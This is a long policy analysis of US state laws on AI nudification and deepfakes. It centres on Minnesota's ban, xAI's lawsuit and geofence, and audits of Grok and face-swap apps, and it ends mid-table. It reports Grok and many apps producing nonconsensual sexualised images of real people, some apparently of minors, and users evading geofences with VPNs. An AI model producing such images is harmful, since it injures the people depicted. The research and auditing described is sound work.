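When someone asks a generator to edit a picture, the company's servers receive the request with an IP address, the number the network uses to route the reply. The company looks up that number in a commercial database that matches blocks of addresses to places. If the database places the address in Minnesota, the server applies its Minnesota settings. These might remove the editing button or make the filter refuse borderline requests that it would accept from Iowa. The underlying model can be the same in both states.

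IP geolocation databases identify a user's country well but are less accurate about the state. Mobile carriers often pass traffic through a hub in another state, so a phone in Moorhead, Minnesota, may appear to be in Chicago. An employee whose firm routes all its traffic through its head office appears to be there.

Even a small error rate in locating users matters when the state with the stricter rule is small. In an invented example, a generator receives a million editing requests a day, 20,000 of them from Minnesota. The location database places 5 per cent of the Minnesota requests in other states, and 0.2 per cent of all other requests in Minnesota. Each day the generator then fails to apply its Minnesota filter to 1,000 requests from the state and wrongly applies it to 1,960 from elsewhere. About one in eleven of the requests under the stricter filter comes from outside Minnesota.

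A phone can determine its location far more precisely using satellites, Wi-Fi networks and cell towers. But the user has to agree to share that location, and many people would not do so just to edit a photograph. Sports-betting apps insist on it because betting laws differ by state and regulators require proof of where each bettor is. Other companies could also locate their users reliably if they required location sharing and accepted that this would annoy them.

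Billing addresses and account details show where customers live, which may not be where they are. A company that relies on them would block a Minnesotan on holiday in Florida and serve a Floridian visiting Minneapolis. These records also don't show where the person in a photograph lives, which matters under a law like Montana's, whose likeness right belongs to Montana residents.

Users can also hide their location with a VPN, which replaces their IP address with that of a server somewhere else. Companies can buy lists of known VPN addresses and refuse requests from them, or check the apparent location against the billing address, but some services route traffic through ordinary home connections and are hard to detect. When Pornhub blocked Utah in 2023 instead of checking its users' ages, online searches for VPNs jumped there. A geofence probably deters casual users more than someone who has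 already decided to make nude pictures of colleagues, because that person has more reason to get around it.

### xAI's promise of January 2026

According to a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed against xAI in California on 23 January, the company added a feature in December 2025 that let X users tag Grok under someone else's photograph and ask it to change the picture. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly. The complaint alleges that users soon discovered that Grok would undress women in photographs.

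Levy and Ortutay (2026) report in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech* that xAI announced two restrictions after a worldwide backlash. The company said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis, underwear and other revealing attire". That statement did not mention location. xAI also said it would geoblock such edits where they were illegal.

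The first measure appears to apply to everyone, but it covers only the Grok account on X. In the second, xAI openly committed to geofencing more than three months before Minnesota passed its ban. xAI would not have needed geofencing if it intended to follow the strictest law everywhere.

It was also unclear which places the promise covered. Texas already made it an offence to create an intimate deepfake without consent, but it exempted developers, so a user's edit could be illegal there without xAI breaking the law. Few US laws on intimate images clearly cover pictures of people in bikinis. A block that applied only where such edits were illegal may therefore have changed very little in the United States at first.

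### What Minnesota banned

Minnesota's House of Representatives passed HF 1606 on 23 April 2026 with one vote against, and the Senate passed it unanimously six days later. Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August. Three women had testified that a man they all knew and trusted had made fake nude images of them. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account and done the same to more than 80 other women.

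The law defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image or video so that it shows an intimate part not shown in the original, unaltered image of an identifiable person. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person depicted. The state's sexual assault law defines "intimate part" as the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast.

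MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the law as covering website operators, software developers and others who let users make nudified images. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows a user to access, download or use a nudification service, and victims can sue for damages. Liability does not depend on the state of mind of the user or the company.

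The state exempts tools that depend on a person's own technical or artistic skill, and gives Photoshop as an example of software that someone may still use to make such a picture by hand. Photoshop has also had a built-in image generator since 2023, so the exemption presumably covers manual work with its brushes but not a typed request to its AI.

xAI complains that the definition of an intimate part covers areas people routinely show in public. The state's answer, in the brief that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office filed on 14 August, is that the person's own choice matters. A competitive swimmer photographed in a speedo has chosen to appear that way. If an AI tool takes a picture of a fully clothed man and puts him in a speedo, the state says that the ban applies. On that reading it would also cover many bikini edits, including the kind that caused the outcry in January, and this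 removes some of the doubt about whether the words "intimate part" reach them. No court has adopted the reading, and the state suggested that the federal judge ask the Minnesota Supreme Court if the meaning was unclear.

### What xAI switched off

xAI sued on 27 July and asked for emergency relief two days later. It told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users for fear of fines, as MPR News reported.

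By the time the judge ruled in September, the company had acted. Ticong lists what xAI says it did:

- It disabled the capability to nudify for users in Minnesota.
- It added Minnesota-specific restrictions to Grok Imagine, its image and video tool.
- It moderated over 10 per cent more of the image-editing prompts that came from Minnesota.

The last figure is the only public measure of what the geofence did, and it is hard to interpret. If Grok had been blocking 5 of every 100 editing requests from Minnesota, a 10 per cent rise would bring that to 5.5, a slight change, while a rise of ten percentage points would bring it to 15, which would be very noticeable to users. The figure also does not separate requests that the law forbids from harmless ones that the stricter filter blocked by mistake.

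The figure also comes from xAI, a litigant with a reason to make the law look burdensome. The state complained that xAI's only evidence was one declaration with little detail and one policy document. Still, xAI's claim that it made the change is more credible than its claim about the size of the change, because it was making the statement to a court, and falsely claiming to have complied would have exposed it to fines of half a million dollars each.

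xAI's acceptable-use policy already forbade users to nudify real people, so full enforcement should have left little to disable in Minnesota. There are two likely explanations, and both may be true. One is that Minnesota's ban covers images that the policy may allow, such as a consenting adult's nude edit of herself. The other is that the policy was stopping fewer forbidden images than it should have, in which case xAI tightened its safeguards in Minnesota and left them looser in other states.

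### Is a picture generator a tool or a speaker?

How long the geofence lasts will probably depend on the arguments in *X.AI v. Ellison*. xAI argues that the ban restricts speech because of its content, so the court should apply strict scrutiny. TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* quotes the company calling the law a "clumsy attempt to prohibit nudification".

Minnesota replies that its law regulates a product feature. It compares Grok's editing function to computer code for 3D-printed guns and software that breaks DVD copy protection, which courts have treated as functional rather than expressive. If so, the law has to pass only the easier test for content-neutral laws. The state also argues that any speech belongs to the users, since xAI described Grok's output in its complaint as "images and videos that users create".

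If users create the pictures, xAI looks more like the passive host that Section 230 protects, but it has a weaker claim that Minnesota is restricting xAI's own speech. If Grok is the speaker, xAI has a stronger speech claim but looks less like a passive host.

The state's analogy to software that breaks digital locks also has a weakness, because that software does the same thing whatever film is on the disc. Minnesota's ban applies to an image editor only when the resulting picture shows certain body parts of a certain kind of person, so someone has to look at the picture to know whether the ban applies. The state's best reply is that courts have sometimes treated a law as content-neutral even when officials had to read or view the material to apply it, and it cites a 2022 Supreme Court decision on billboards in Austin, Texas.

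### Overbreadth, consent and strict liability

xAI brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all its applications and not only as applied to the company. To win on free-speech grounds, it must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. Sexual images of children, obscenity and non-consensual sexual images of adults all fall on the legitimate side, and the state argues that they make up most of what the law prevents. xAI does not dispute that the state may ban distributing fake nudes of real people without their consent.

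xAI's examples of overreach include a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. It also objects that the law makes no exception for artistic, medical or journalistic images, or for images whose subject agreed. Minnesota answers that parody falls outside the definition because nobody would mistake it for fact, and that a satirist can use Photoshop. The first answer is shaky. A shirtless president wrestling a bear may be plainly satirical as an event while the chest looks entirely real, and the statute asks only whether a reasonable person would believe that the intimate part belongs to him.

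On consent, the state argues that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. This follows the reasoning in the DVD case, in which a court accepted that a teacher could not use decryption software to show a film clip because she could use an ordinary DVD player. The argument works reasonably well for a couple exchanging pictures, but less well for a patient who wants to see a realistic simulation of her body after breast reconstruction, because the result can't be photographed yet.

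The dispute over strict liability affects other developers more. xAI says the law punishes even providers that forbid nudification and enforce the ban, and has no safe harbour for good faith. A company whose users made 100,000 such images could face penalties of $50 billion. Minnesota cites xAI's own figures as proof that the company can find illegal use and has failed to stop it. In its complaint, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that 244 arrests had followed.

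This is a better answer to xAI than to the general objection. A smaller developer with excellent filters and no record of abuse would owe the same penalty per image if one user found a way around the filters. The state also doesn't explain what happens when a Minnesotan uses a VPN to appear to be in Nebraska. As the law stands, the developer's best argument might be that it did not "allow" a use that the user hid from it. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects the appeal to help settle what state of mind the government must prove to hold an AI company liable.

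xAI's own policy against nudification helps both sides. The company points to it as evidence of good faith. Minnesota argues that a company which bans its users from making these pictures, and sues them when they do, can hardly go to court to defend their right to make them. It also argues that laws aimed at users and platforms, such as the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, had been in place while the abuse grew. In the state's image, relying on them is like putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. More than half of victims, according to testimony that the brief cites, do not know who made the pictures.

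The federal government also filed a statement comparing Minnesota's law with federal laws against the same kind of harm, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026).

### Four rulings in nine weeks

None of the four rulings decided whether the ban is constitutional. Judge Donovan Frank of the federal district court in Minnesota issued the first three, and the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court above him, issued the last.

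| Date in 2026 | What xAI asked for | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | A temporary restraining order, before the ban took effect | Refused | xAI had waited almost three months after the signing |
| 4 September | A preliminary injunction, for the length of the lawsuit | Refused | xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and the public interest favoured the state |
| 9 September | An injunction during the appeal | Refused | The same reasons |
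| 2 October | The same injunction, from the Eighth Circuit | Granted | The court gave none |

In July the judge asked the two sides to agree to leave things as they were until he could hear the case on a normal timetable. They could not agree, so he scheduled an expedited hearing for 19 August, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

xAI's delay in suing was hard to explain. Minnesota pointed out that its ban on prediction markets, which the governor signed on 26 May, was due to take effect on the same day as the nudification ban. Challengers to the prediction-market ban had filed three suits by 3 June, and a judge ruled on 27 July, the day xAI filed its complaint.

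The geofence counted against xAI. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026) argued on 31 July that any harm was minor because the company could adjust its tool, and by September xAI had done so. Turning the feature off in Minnesota made the threat of enormous fines less immediate. The remaining harm was mostly the possible loss of some users and revenue, which courts do not usually treat as irreparable. In his September ruling, Judge Frank called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later. A developer that wants a court to block a law quickly therefore weakens its claim to urgent relief if it complies, and risks penalties while it waits if it does not.

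On 9 September, the judge stood by his reasoning and refused to freeze Minnesota's AI "nudify" law during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*). The Eighth Circuit then paused the law in a single sentence (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*). On appeal, xAI disputed that it had delayed and said that Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people.

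The October order is weak evidence that the appeals judges think the ban unconstitutional, because they gave no reasons for it. Judges do normally weigh the strength of a case, among other things, before granting such an order. The same court had refused a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's election deepfake law in February, and the state had relied on that decision to argue that even a free-speech plaintiff must prove irreparable harm.

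### After the injunction

Minnesota could enforce the ban against xAI for about two months. The appeal was still pending in early November, and it is not publicly known whether xAI has lifted its restrictions in the state. If Grok was undressing people in images in Minneapolis in late October, that would not have been non-compliance, because the state could not enforce the ban against xAI at that time.

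xAI has reasons to keep the restrictions even so. The Eighth Circuit could still uphold the ban, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether a state may punish a company for what it did under an injunction that a higher court later lifts. With penalties of $500,000 per image, a cautious lawyer would want the geofence to stay up until the appeal was over. Against that, xAI warned the court that changing Grok could cost it money and users, which gives it a reason to undo the changes while it can.

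It is less clear whether other developers are protected. In the district court, xAI asked for an order protecting xAI, and in 2025 the Supreme Court limited federal judges' power to protect anyone beyond the parties to a case. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, but if the Eighth Circuit granted only what xAI originally requested, the ban still applies to every other company that offers such a tool in Minnesota, including the makers of the small undressing apps it most obviously targets.

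The Minnesota restrictions became public because xAI had to describe them in order to sue. If it had neither sued nor announced the restrictions, outsiders could have discovered them only by comparing results inside and outside the state. Other developers may have made similar changes without telling anyone.

### Face recognition in Illinois and Texas

Companies were withholding features from particular states well before Minnesota acted, mainly because of laws on biometric data, which are body measurements that can identify a person. Illinois's 2008 statute requires a company to get a written release before it collects someone's face scan or voiceprint. If it doesn't, the person can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. Texas also requires consent, but only its attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

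In December 2025 Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, launched Familiar Faces, a feature that recognises regular visitors. Ring did not offer it in Illinois, Texas or the city of Portland, Oregon, which has its own restrictions on facial recognition. Illinois and Texas have about one in eight Americans, so Amazon gave up a far larger market than Minnesota's. Google also leaves face recognition out of its Nest cameras in Illinois.

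These features resemble nudification in that the law requires consent from someone other than the customer. A delivery driver who walks up to a doorbell has not given consent, and Ring has no practical way to ask him before the camera scans his face. A woman whose photograph someone else uploads to an image editor is in the same position. Where customers scan only their own faces, a consent screen could solve the problem, but companies do not always use one. In 2018 Google withheld a feature that matched users' selfies to museum portraits in Illinois and Texas.

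Google Photos grouped pictures by face in Illinois as it did elsewhere, and in 2022 Google agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over the feature. Google appears to have become more careful since. According to press reports in 2025, a new Google Photos tool that edits pictures on a spoken or typed request was unavailable to users in Texas and Illinois.

Fear of lawsuits can make a company withhold more than the law requires. In 2022 Meta switched off some face filters and avatars on Facebook and Instagram in Texas and Illinois. It said that they did not use facial recognition and that the states' laws did not apply to them, but that it wanted to avoid meritless litigation. Fear of lawsuits may also explain why the number of blocked Grok prompts rose in Minnesota, even though xAI already prohibited the worst of them.

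The comparison has limits because biometric laws regulate the data a company collects, and the company knows when it is scanning a face. A nudification ban regulates the result of a user's request, so the company has to predict what the picture will show. That makes turning off a whole category of edits more attractive than judging each one.

### Election and voice laws

No developer is publicly known to have geofenced a generator because of a state's election deepfake or voice law. Such a change could easily go unnoticed, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for a visible feature like Ring's. Still, the laws give developers little reason to geofence.

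Minnesota is the clearest comparison because it has both kinds of statute, and Musk's companies have sued over both. The election law, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), applies only to people who spread a deepfake or agree to do so, so a developer can comply without changing its generator. HF 1606, by contrast, applies to the developer as soon as a user makes an image the law covers.

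A geofence would do little to enforce a state voice law. If a company withheld an app that imitates famous singers from users in Tennessee, a fan in Ohio could still use it to make a song with a Nashville singer's voice, and people in Tennessee could hear it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers making a voice available to the public as well as distributing the tool, so the geofence would remove only part of the company's risk. Removing the singer's voice everywhere would be safer.

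### Which laws produce a geofence

The known cases share some features that the other deepfake laws lack.

| Law | Who has the duty | Highest fixed sum | Can the company switch off one feature? | Known geofence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota nudification ban | The company offering the tool | $500,000 per violation | Yes, sexualised edits of real people | Grok |
| Illinois biometric law | The company collecting the scan | $5,000 per person | Yes, face recognition | Ring, Nest |
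| Texas biometric law | The company collecting the scan | $25,000 per violation | Yes, face recognition | Ring |
| Minnesota election deepfake law | The person spreading the deepfake | Criminal penalties | Not without judging how users will share a video | None known |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act | The publisher, and distributors of certain tools | None | Partly, by removing named voices | None known |

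A duty on the toolmaker seems close to essential, since a company has little reason to rebuild its product for a law that punishes only its customers. A large penalty matters because it makes ignoring the law more expensive than building a second version, as the cost comparison for a single strict state suggested. The company must also be able to remove the forbidden function without spoiling the rest of the product. In Minnesota, Grok can still colour a drawing of a dinosaur, but a video generator that could not show any politician would be much less useful to journalists and comedians.

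How strictly the law states the duty also matters. Arkansas, like Minnesota, puts responsibility on the developer, but it asks for reasonable safeguards. A developer would probably respond by building a better filter, and would then have little reason to keep it from users in other states. Minnesota's ban has no such standard, so a company that cannot guarantee its filter has reason to turn the feature off, but in as few states as possible. The looser wording might therefore improve the product for everyone, while the stricter wording is more likely to protect people in only one state. This is a conjecture from two statutes, and no developer is known to have changed its product because of Arkansas's law.

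Texas imposes a weaker duty. Levy and Ortutay describe a 2025 law that lets the person shown in a nudified image sue the owner of the website or app. The owner is liable only if it knew that the person had not consented, or if it failed to remove the image promptly when told. A company can meet that duty by handling complaints quickly, and it does not need to know which state anyone is in until a complaint arrives.

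## Tests of what the products allow

The public knows about Grok's Minnesota restrictions mainly from xAI's statements in court. Researchers and reporters have gathered more independent evidence about generators by testing them and by counting the content that the generators put online. Most of this work concerns sexual images, and much of it is about Grok.

### Counting Grok's images

In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly, and sorted them with AI software and manual review. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions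 of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, and judged that 101 of those probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably showed children.

Because the sample is large, the main estimate has a margin of error of only about 31,000 images either way at the 95 per cent confidence level. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 pictures, and its range at the same level is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither margin includes classification errors, which could matter more. If one in 20 of the images classed as sexualised were misclassified, the total would fall by about 150,000.

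The CCDH's definition was also broad, covering anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that the group did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented. The total could therefore include a woman who asked Grok to brighten a photo of herself in a swimsuit.

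RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, gave the 3 million figure to Minnesota legislators in March, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office repeated it in court to defend the nudification ban. The figure is good evidence of the scale of the problem, but it is not an estimate of how many images would have broken the ban, because the ban's definition is narrower than the CCDH's.

Two other groups measured Grok's output at about the same time. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) analysed 525,000 images for The New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reported a study by the European nonprofit AI Forensics.

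| Study | Images examined | Dates | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000, drawn at random | 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised, counting men, women and children |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire, 81% of them women |

The last two results are closer than they look, because 81 per cent of 53 per cent is 43 per cent. The CCDH's higher share probably reflects its wider definition and its inclusion of men and children. The detection company Copyleaks saw far fewer non-consensual sexualised images, about one a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The CCDH's total works out at 190 a minute. Copyleaks counted only the stream of images it was watching and called its figure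 conservative.

All these studies measure what users asked for as well as what Grok allowed. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. That increase could have happened without any change in Grok's safeguards. The counts also leave out refused requests, so they cannot be used to calculate a refusal rate.

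### Retests after X's new limits

X announced on 14 January that Grok's account would stop editing real people into revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues reported that by 22 January the account was largely ignoring requests for bikinis but still putting people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website still made sexual content in private.

AI Forensics looked at 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). The finding covers sexual content in general, and some of it may have shown invented adults, which Grok's "spicy mode" permitted.

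Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok dozens of prompts after the new limits. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok refused some requests but fulfilled others, even when the reporters told it that the person shown had not consented. This is better evidence about the safeguards than a count of public posts, because the reporters chose the requests and knew whether the people shown had consented. However, a few dozen prompts are too few for a reliable failure rate, and the test took place six months before Minnesota's ban took effect.

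### Face-swap apps in the app stores

For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched the Apple and Google app stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They excluded 265, mostly because the app could not swap faces between two pictures of the user's choice, had left the store or did not work. They tested whether each of the remaining 155 would put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using the same four pairs of AI-generated pictures for every app. The pairs showed a man and a woman with lighter skin and a man and a woman with darker skin.

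Of the 155 apps, 109 complied every time, 30 refused every time and 16 did both. Eight of those 16 failed only on a person with darker skin, which suggests their nudity filters worked less well on darker bodies. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, calls the scale of the problem "pretty surprising" in Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* and says that the app developers, Apple and Google are not taking the necessary precautions.

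On iPhones, 80 per cent of the apps were unsafe, compared with 59 per cent on Android, a gap too large to be due to chance. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that store policy may explain the gap, because Google requires apps with generative AI to block restricted content and Apple has no specific rule of that kind. The two stores also have different developers, which may explain the gap instead. If Google's policy is the cause, a private rule backed by the threat of removal made the apps somewhat safer, but most of those it covered were still unsafe.

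None of the 155 store descriptions mentioned nudification, so a law aimed at tools whose main purpose is sexual imagery, such as California's AB 621, would be hard to use against an app marketed as a way to make friends laugh. Minnesota's ban depends on what the service does, so it would probably cover all 109 apps. Enforcement would often be difficult, though, because only three of the 70 Android apps came from developers with a US address.

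The study appeared in May 2026, about ten weeks before Minnesota's ban took effect. Repeating the test in Minneapolis in August would have shown whether any of the 109 had changed.

### Cloned voices, election pictures and labels

Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, reviewed six voice-cloning companies in March 2025. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) only asked users to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had added technical steps that made it harder to clone someone without their knowledge. By then, Tennessee's ELVIS Act had been in force for eight months. The four companies were not necessarily breaking it, since a company that doesn't check for consent seldom knows when someone hasn't given it. But they were clearly checking consent less carefully than a company would if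 it wanted to be legally safe in every state.

The CCDH ran the best-known election tests in 2024. In March it gave 40 election prompts to each of four image generators: ChatGPT Plus, Midjourney, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. It got misleading election pictures in 41 per cent of the 160 tests, and in 65 per cent of those on Midjourney. In May it asked six voice tools to imitate eight politicians, each making five false statements, and 80 per cent of the 240 attempts produced a convincing clip. ElevenLabs blocked the voices of American and British politicians but not those of European Union leaders. Because the block depended on whose voice was imitated, it would protect a blocked candidate against users in any state.

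Developers have replaced most of the models in those tests, so the results are a poor guide to the 2026 midterms. Even the worst results would not show that a developer was breaking a state election law, because those laws apply to the person who spreads the deepfake.

Labels can fail after an image or video leaves the generator. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with Sora to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. The video had its C2PA record of origin attached when it left OpenAI's app. In an audit that autumn, the publication Indicator found that major platforms had correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of 516 AI-generated test posts. A developer may therefore embed everything Colorado or California requires without viewers seeing a label.

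### Did new rules reduce deepfake pornography?

Legislators also want to know whether people make fewer deepfakes after a rule changes, which product tests don't measure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied two events. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, which made it clear that the bill would become law. MrDeepfakes, the largest site for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May.

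They collected posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on three other sites. Two were sexual forums, which they did not name to avoid sending visitors there, and the third was the "Adult Requests" board on 4chan, an anonymous message site. Of 1,000 opening posts sampled from that board, 86 per cent asked for a sexual deepfake. Many requests described the target as a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

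To estimate what would have happened without the two events, the researchers built a "synthetic control" for each deepfake section. This is a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections, chosen so that its weekly activity matched the deepfake section's before the events. The estimated effect is the gap in activity between the deepfake section and its synthetic control after the events. To check whether such a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as though it had been the affected one.

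| Section | Average weekly change against the synthetic control | Largest gap among all the sections compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors | Yes, of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 more posts and 11 more newly active contributors | Yes, of 51 for posts and 56 for contributors |
| Website B, "Fakes" | 17 more posts | No, 23rd of 43 |
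| Website B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer posts | No, 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, requests | 3,294 more posts | Yes, of 10 |

The ranking compares the size of each gap after the events with the mismatch before them. Activity in most of these sections rose instead of falling. The increase was about half of average weekly volume on Website A, about a third on 4chan and about an eighth on Website B. Each of the three sites had more posts and contributors in the period than MrDeepfakes had in its seven years.

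Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved deepfake activity to other sites without reducing it. The growth on those sites is well documented, but the movement is partly inferred, because they counted activity on each site and did not follow people from MrDeepfakes to the others. The timing also complicates their conclusion, since activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote and around a British compliance deadline under the Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its activity was still recovering when the bill passed. With only ten sections to compare there, any given section would rank first by chance one time in ten. Website B had only recently introduced its "AI-generated" label, which also covers invented people, so some of its growth may come from users adopting the new label. Better and cheaper generators could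 also have raised demand during the same months, and the comparison sections would not show it.

The study cannot isolate the effect of any state's law. Both events were national or global, and the researchers did not know which state anyone was posting from. The number of states with a law on sexual deepfakes also rose from 32 to 45 in the first half of 2025, midway through the study period, so any effect of those laws is mixed with the effects of other changes. The study also does not measure enforcement. The TAKE IT DOWN Act did not require platforms to remove content until May 2026, and the researchers saw no evidence of takedowns on the three sites.

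It also measures forums and their users, so a developer could have tightened its generator in the same months without the change showing up in the figures. At most, these figures are a reason to doubt that a law alone will shrink the trade. One of the unnamed forums appears to have its infrastructure in Belize and offers no formal way to request removal, and a Tennessee or Texas statute is unlikely to change that.

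### What testers may not ask for

The most serious images, sexual images of children, are the hardest to test for, because a successful request produces illegal material and the United States has no exemption for approved testers. England and Wales are preparing a defence for such testers, which will also cover tests for intimate images of adults, according to Mai and colleagues.

The existing evidence about children therefore comes from images that users had already made. The CCDH found its 101 pictures in public posts, and 29 per cent of them were still accessible on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages, and by its estimates 2 per cent of Grok's images showed people who looked 18 or younger. Daffalla and colleagues tested with adults only, so their study does not show whether the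 30 apps that refused nude bodies would have caught a subtler sexual picture of a teenager.

Researchers can use substitutes, such as testing a filter on adult nudity and assuming that it would perform as well on children. Mai and colleagues warn that such results may not carry over, because a model may represent the illegal material differently and offenders may customise the model in ways that the substitute does not imitate. Testers can also check whether someone has specialised a model for abuse without generating any pictures, by feeding random noise through it and examining its internal activity. This has worked on small add-on files, but it requires a copy of the file, so outsiders cannot do it to Grok, which runs on xAI's servers.

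### The missing experiment

None of the tests described here compares one US state with another. The closest is an early 2026 test by WIRED, which compared two countries. *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed* reports that free accounts on Grok's website in both Britain and the United States removed the clothing from pictures of two men. A test of state law would have to send identical requests from a strict state and a lenient one, before and after the law took effect.

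Minnesota's ban would have suited this kind of test well because it was in force against xAI for only two months. Auditors could have recruited testers in Minneapolis and Des Moines, Iowa, and given them new accounts of the same type, opened on the same day. Home internet connections would have been better than mobile ones, which often appear to be in another state. The testers would have sent the same requests at the same hours in July, in late August and again in late October, after the appeals court paused the law.

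The photographs would have to show consenting adult volunteers. Requests would need to fall into at least three groups:

- edits that the ban clearly covers, such as nudity
- edits near its edge, such as swimwear that shows no more than the original photograph
- harmless edits, such as changing the colour of a coat

The third group would show whether a company had blocked more than the law requires, and the second would help establish the company's motive. If a company tightened its rules everywhere in August and the new limit closely followed Minnesota's definition of an intimate part, the law would be a likely cause. Pressure from Apple or advertisers would explain a limit on all revealing clothing at least as well as the law would.

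With invented refusal rates for the first group, the three responses would look like this.

| Response | Minnesota, July | Minnesota, August | Iowa, July | Iowa, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest standard | 40% | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| Geofencing | 40% | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| Non-compliance | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Economists often analyse such data by subtracting the change in one place from the change in the other. Geofencing would produce a difference of 55 percentage points. The other two responses would produce zero, so the auditors would also have to look at the rates in each place. A single round of tests in August could detect geofencing but not show that the law had caused it. The October round would add a further check, because a company that had geofenced reluctantly might return to 40 per cent in Minnesota once the court had paused the ban.

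A company could also refuse 95 per cent of such requests in both states from start to finish. It would be complying, but the test could not show whether it had acted early, when the governor signed the ban in May, or had always refused them. A round of tests before the legislature voted would show which.

Generators can respond differently to the same request, so auditors need to repeat the test. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 50 and 60 per cent at the usual significance threshold, they would need about 400 requests in each state. The number needed depends heavily on the size of the difference, as the two possible readings of xAI's Minnesota figure show. Auditors sending ordinary requests would need about 31,000 in each state to detect a rise in blocked prompts from 5 to 5.5 per cent, but only about 140 to detect a rise from 5 to 15 per cent.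 They would need far fewer if they chose requests close to the law's wording.

Companies can make such work difficult. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh, who leads technology research at the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, says X has obstructed earlier research. X sued the CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from the platform. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. Auditors who ask Grok for nude edits, even of volunteers, might also break xAI's rules and lose their accounts. State attorneys general are better placed to run these tests. Minnesota's could send the requests from its own offices and ask a counterpart in a state without a law like Minnesota's to send the same ones on the same day.

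## Lawsuits and enforcement against developers

People and governments now sue the makers of AI generators fairly often, but seldom under state laws written for likenesses and deepfakes. Virginia's attorney general sued Elon Musk's companies over Grok on 23 November 2026 under the state's consumer protection act rather than its sexual deepfake law, the oldest such law in the country. Oregon's attorney general made the same choice that day.

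The table lists actions against companies that offer a generator. It is not complete, since other voice actors have also sued AI companies.

| Date | Who acted against whom | Legal basis | State likeness or deepfake law? | Latest known result |
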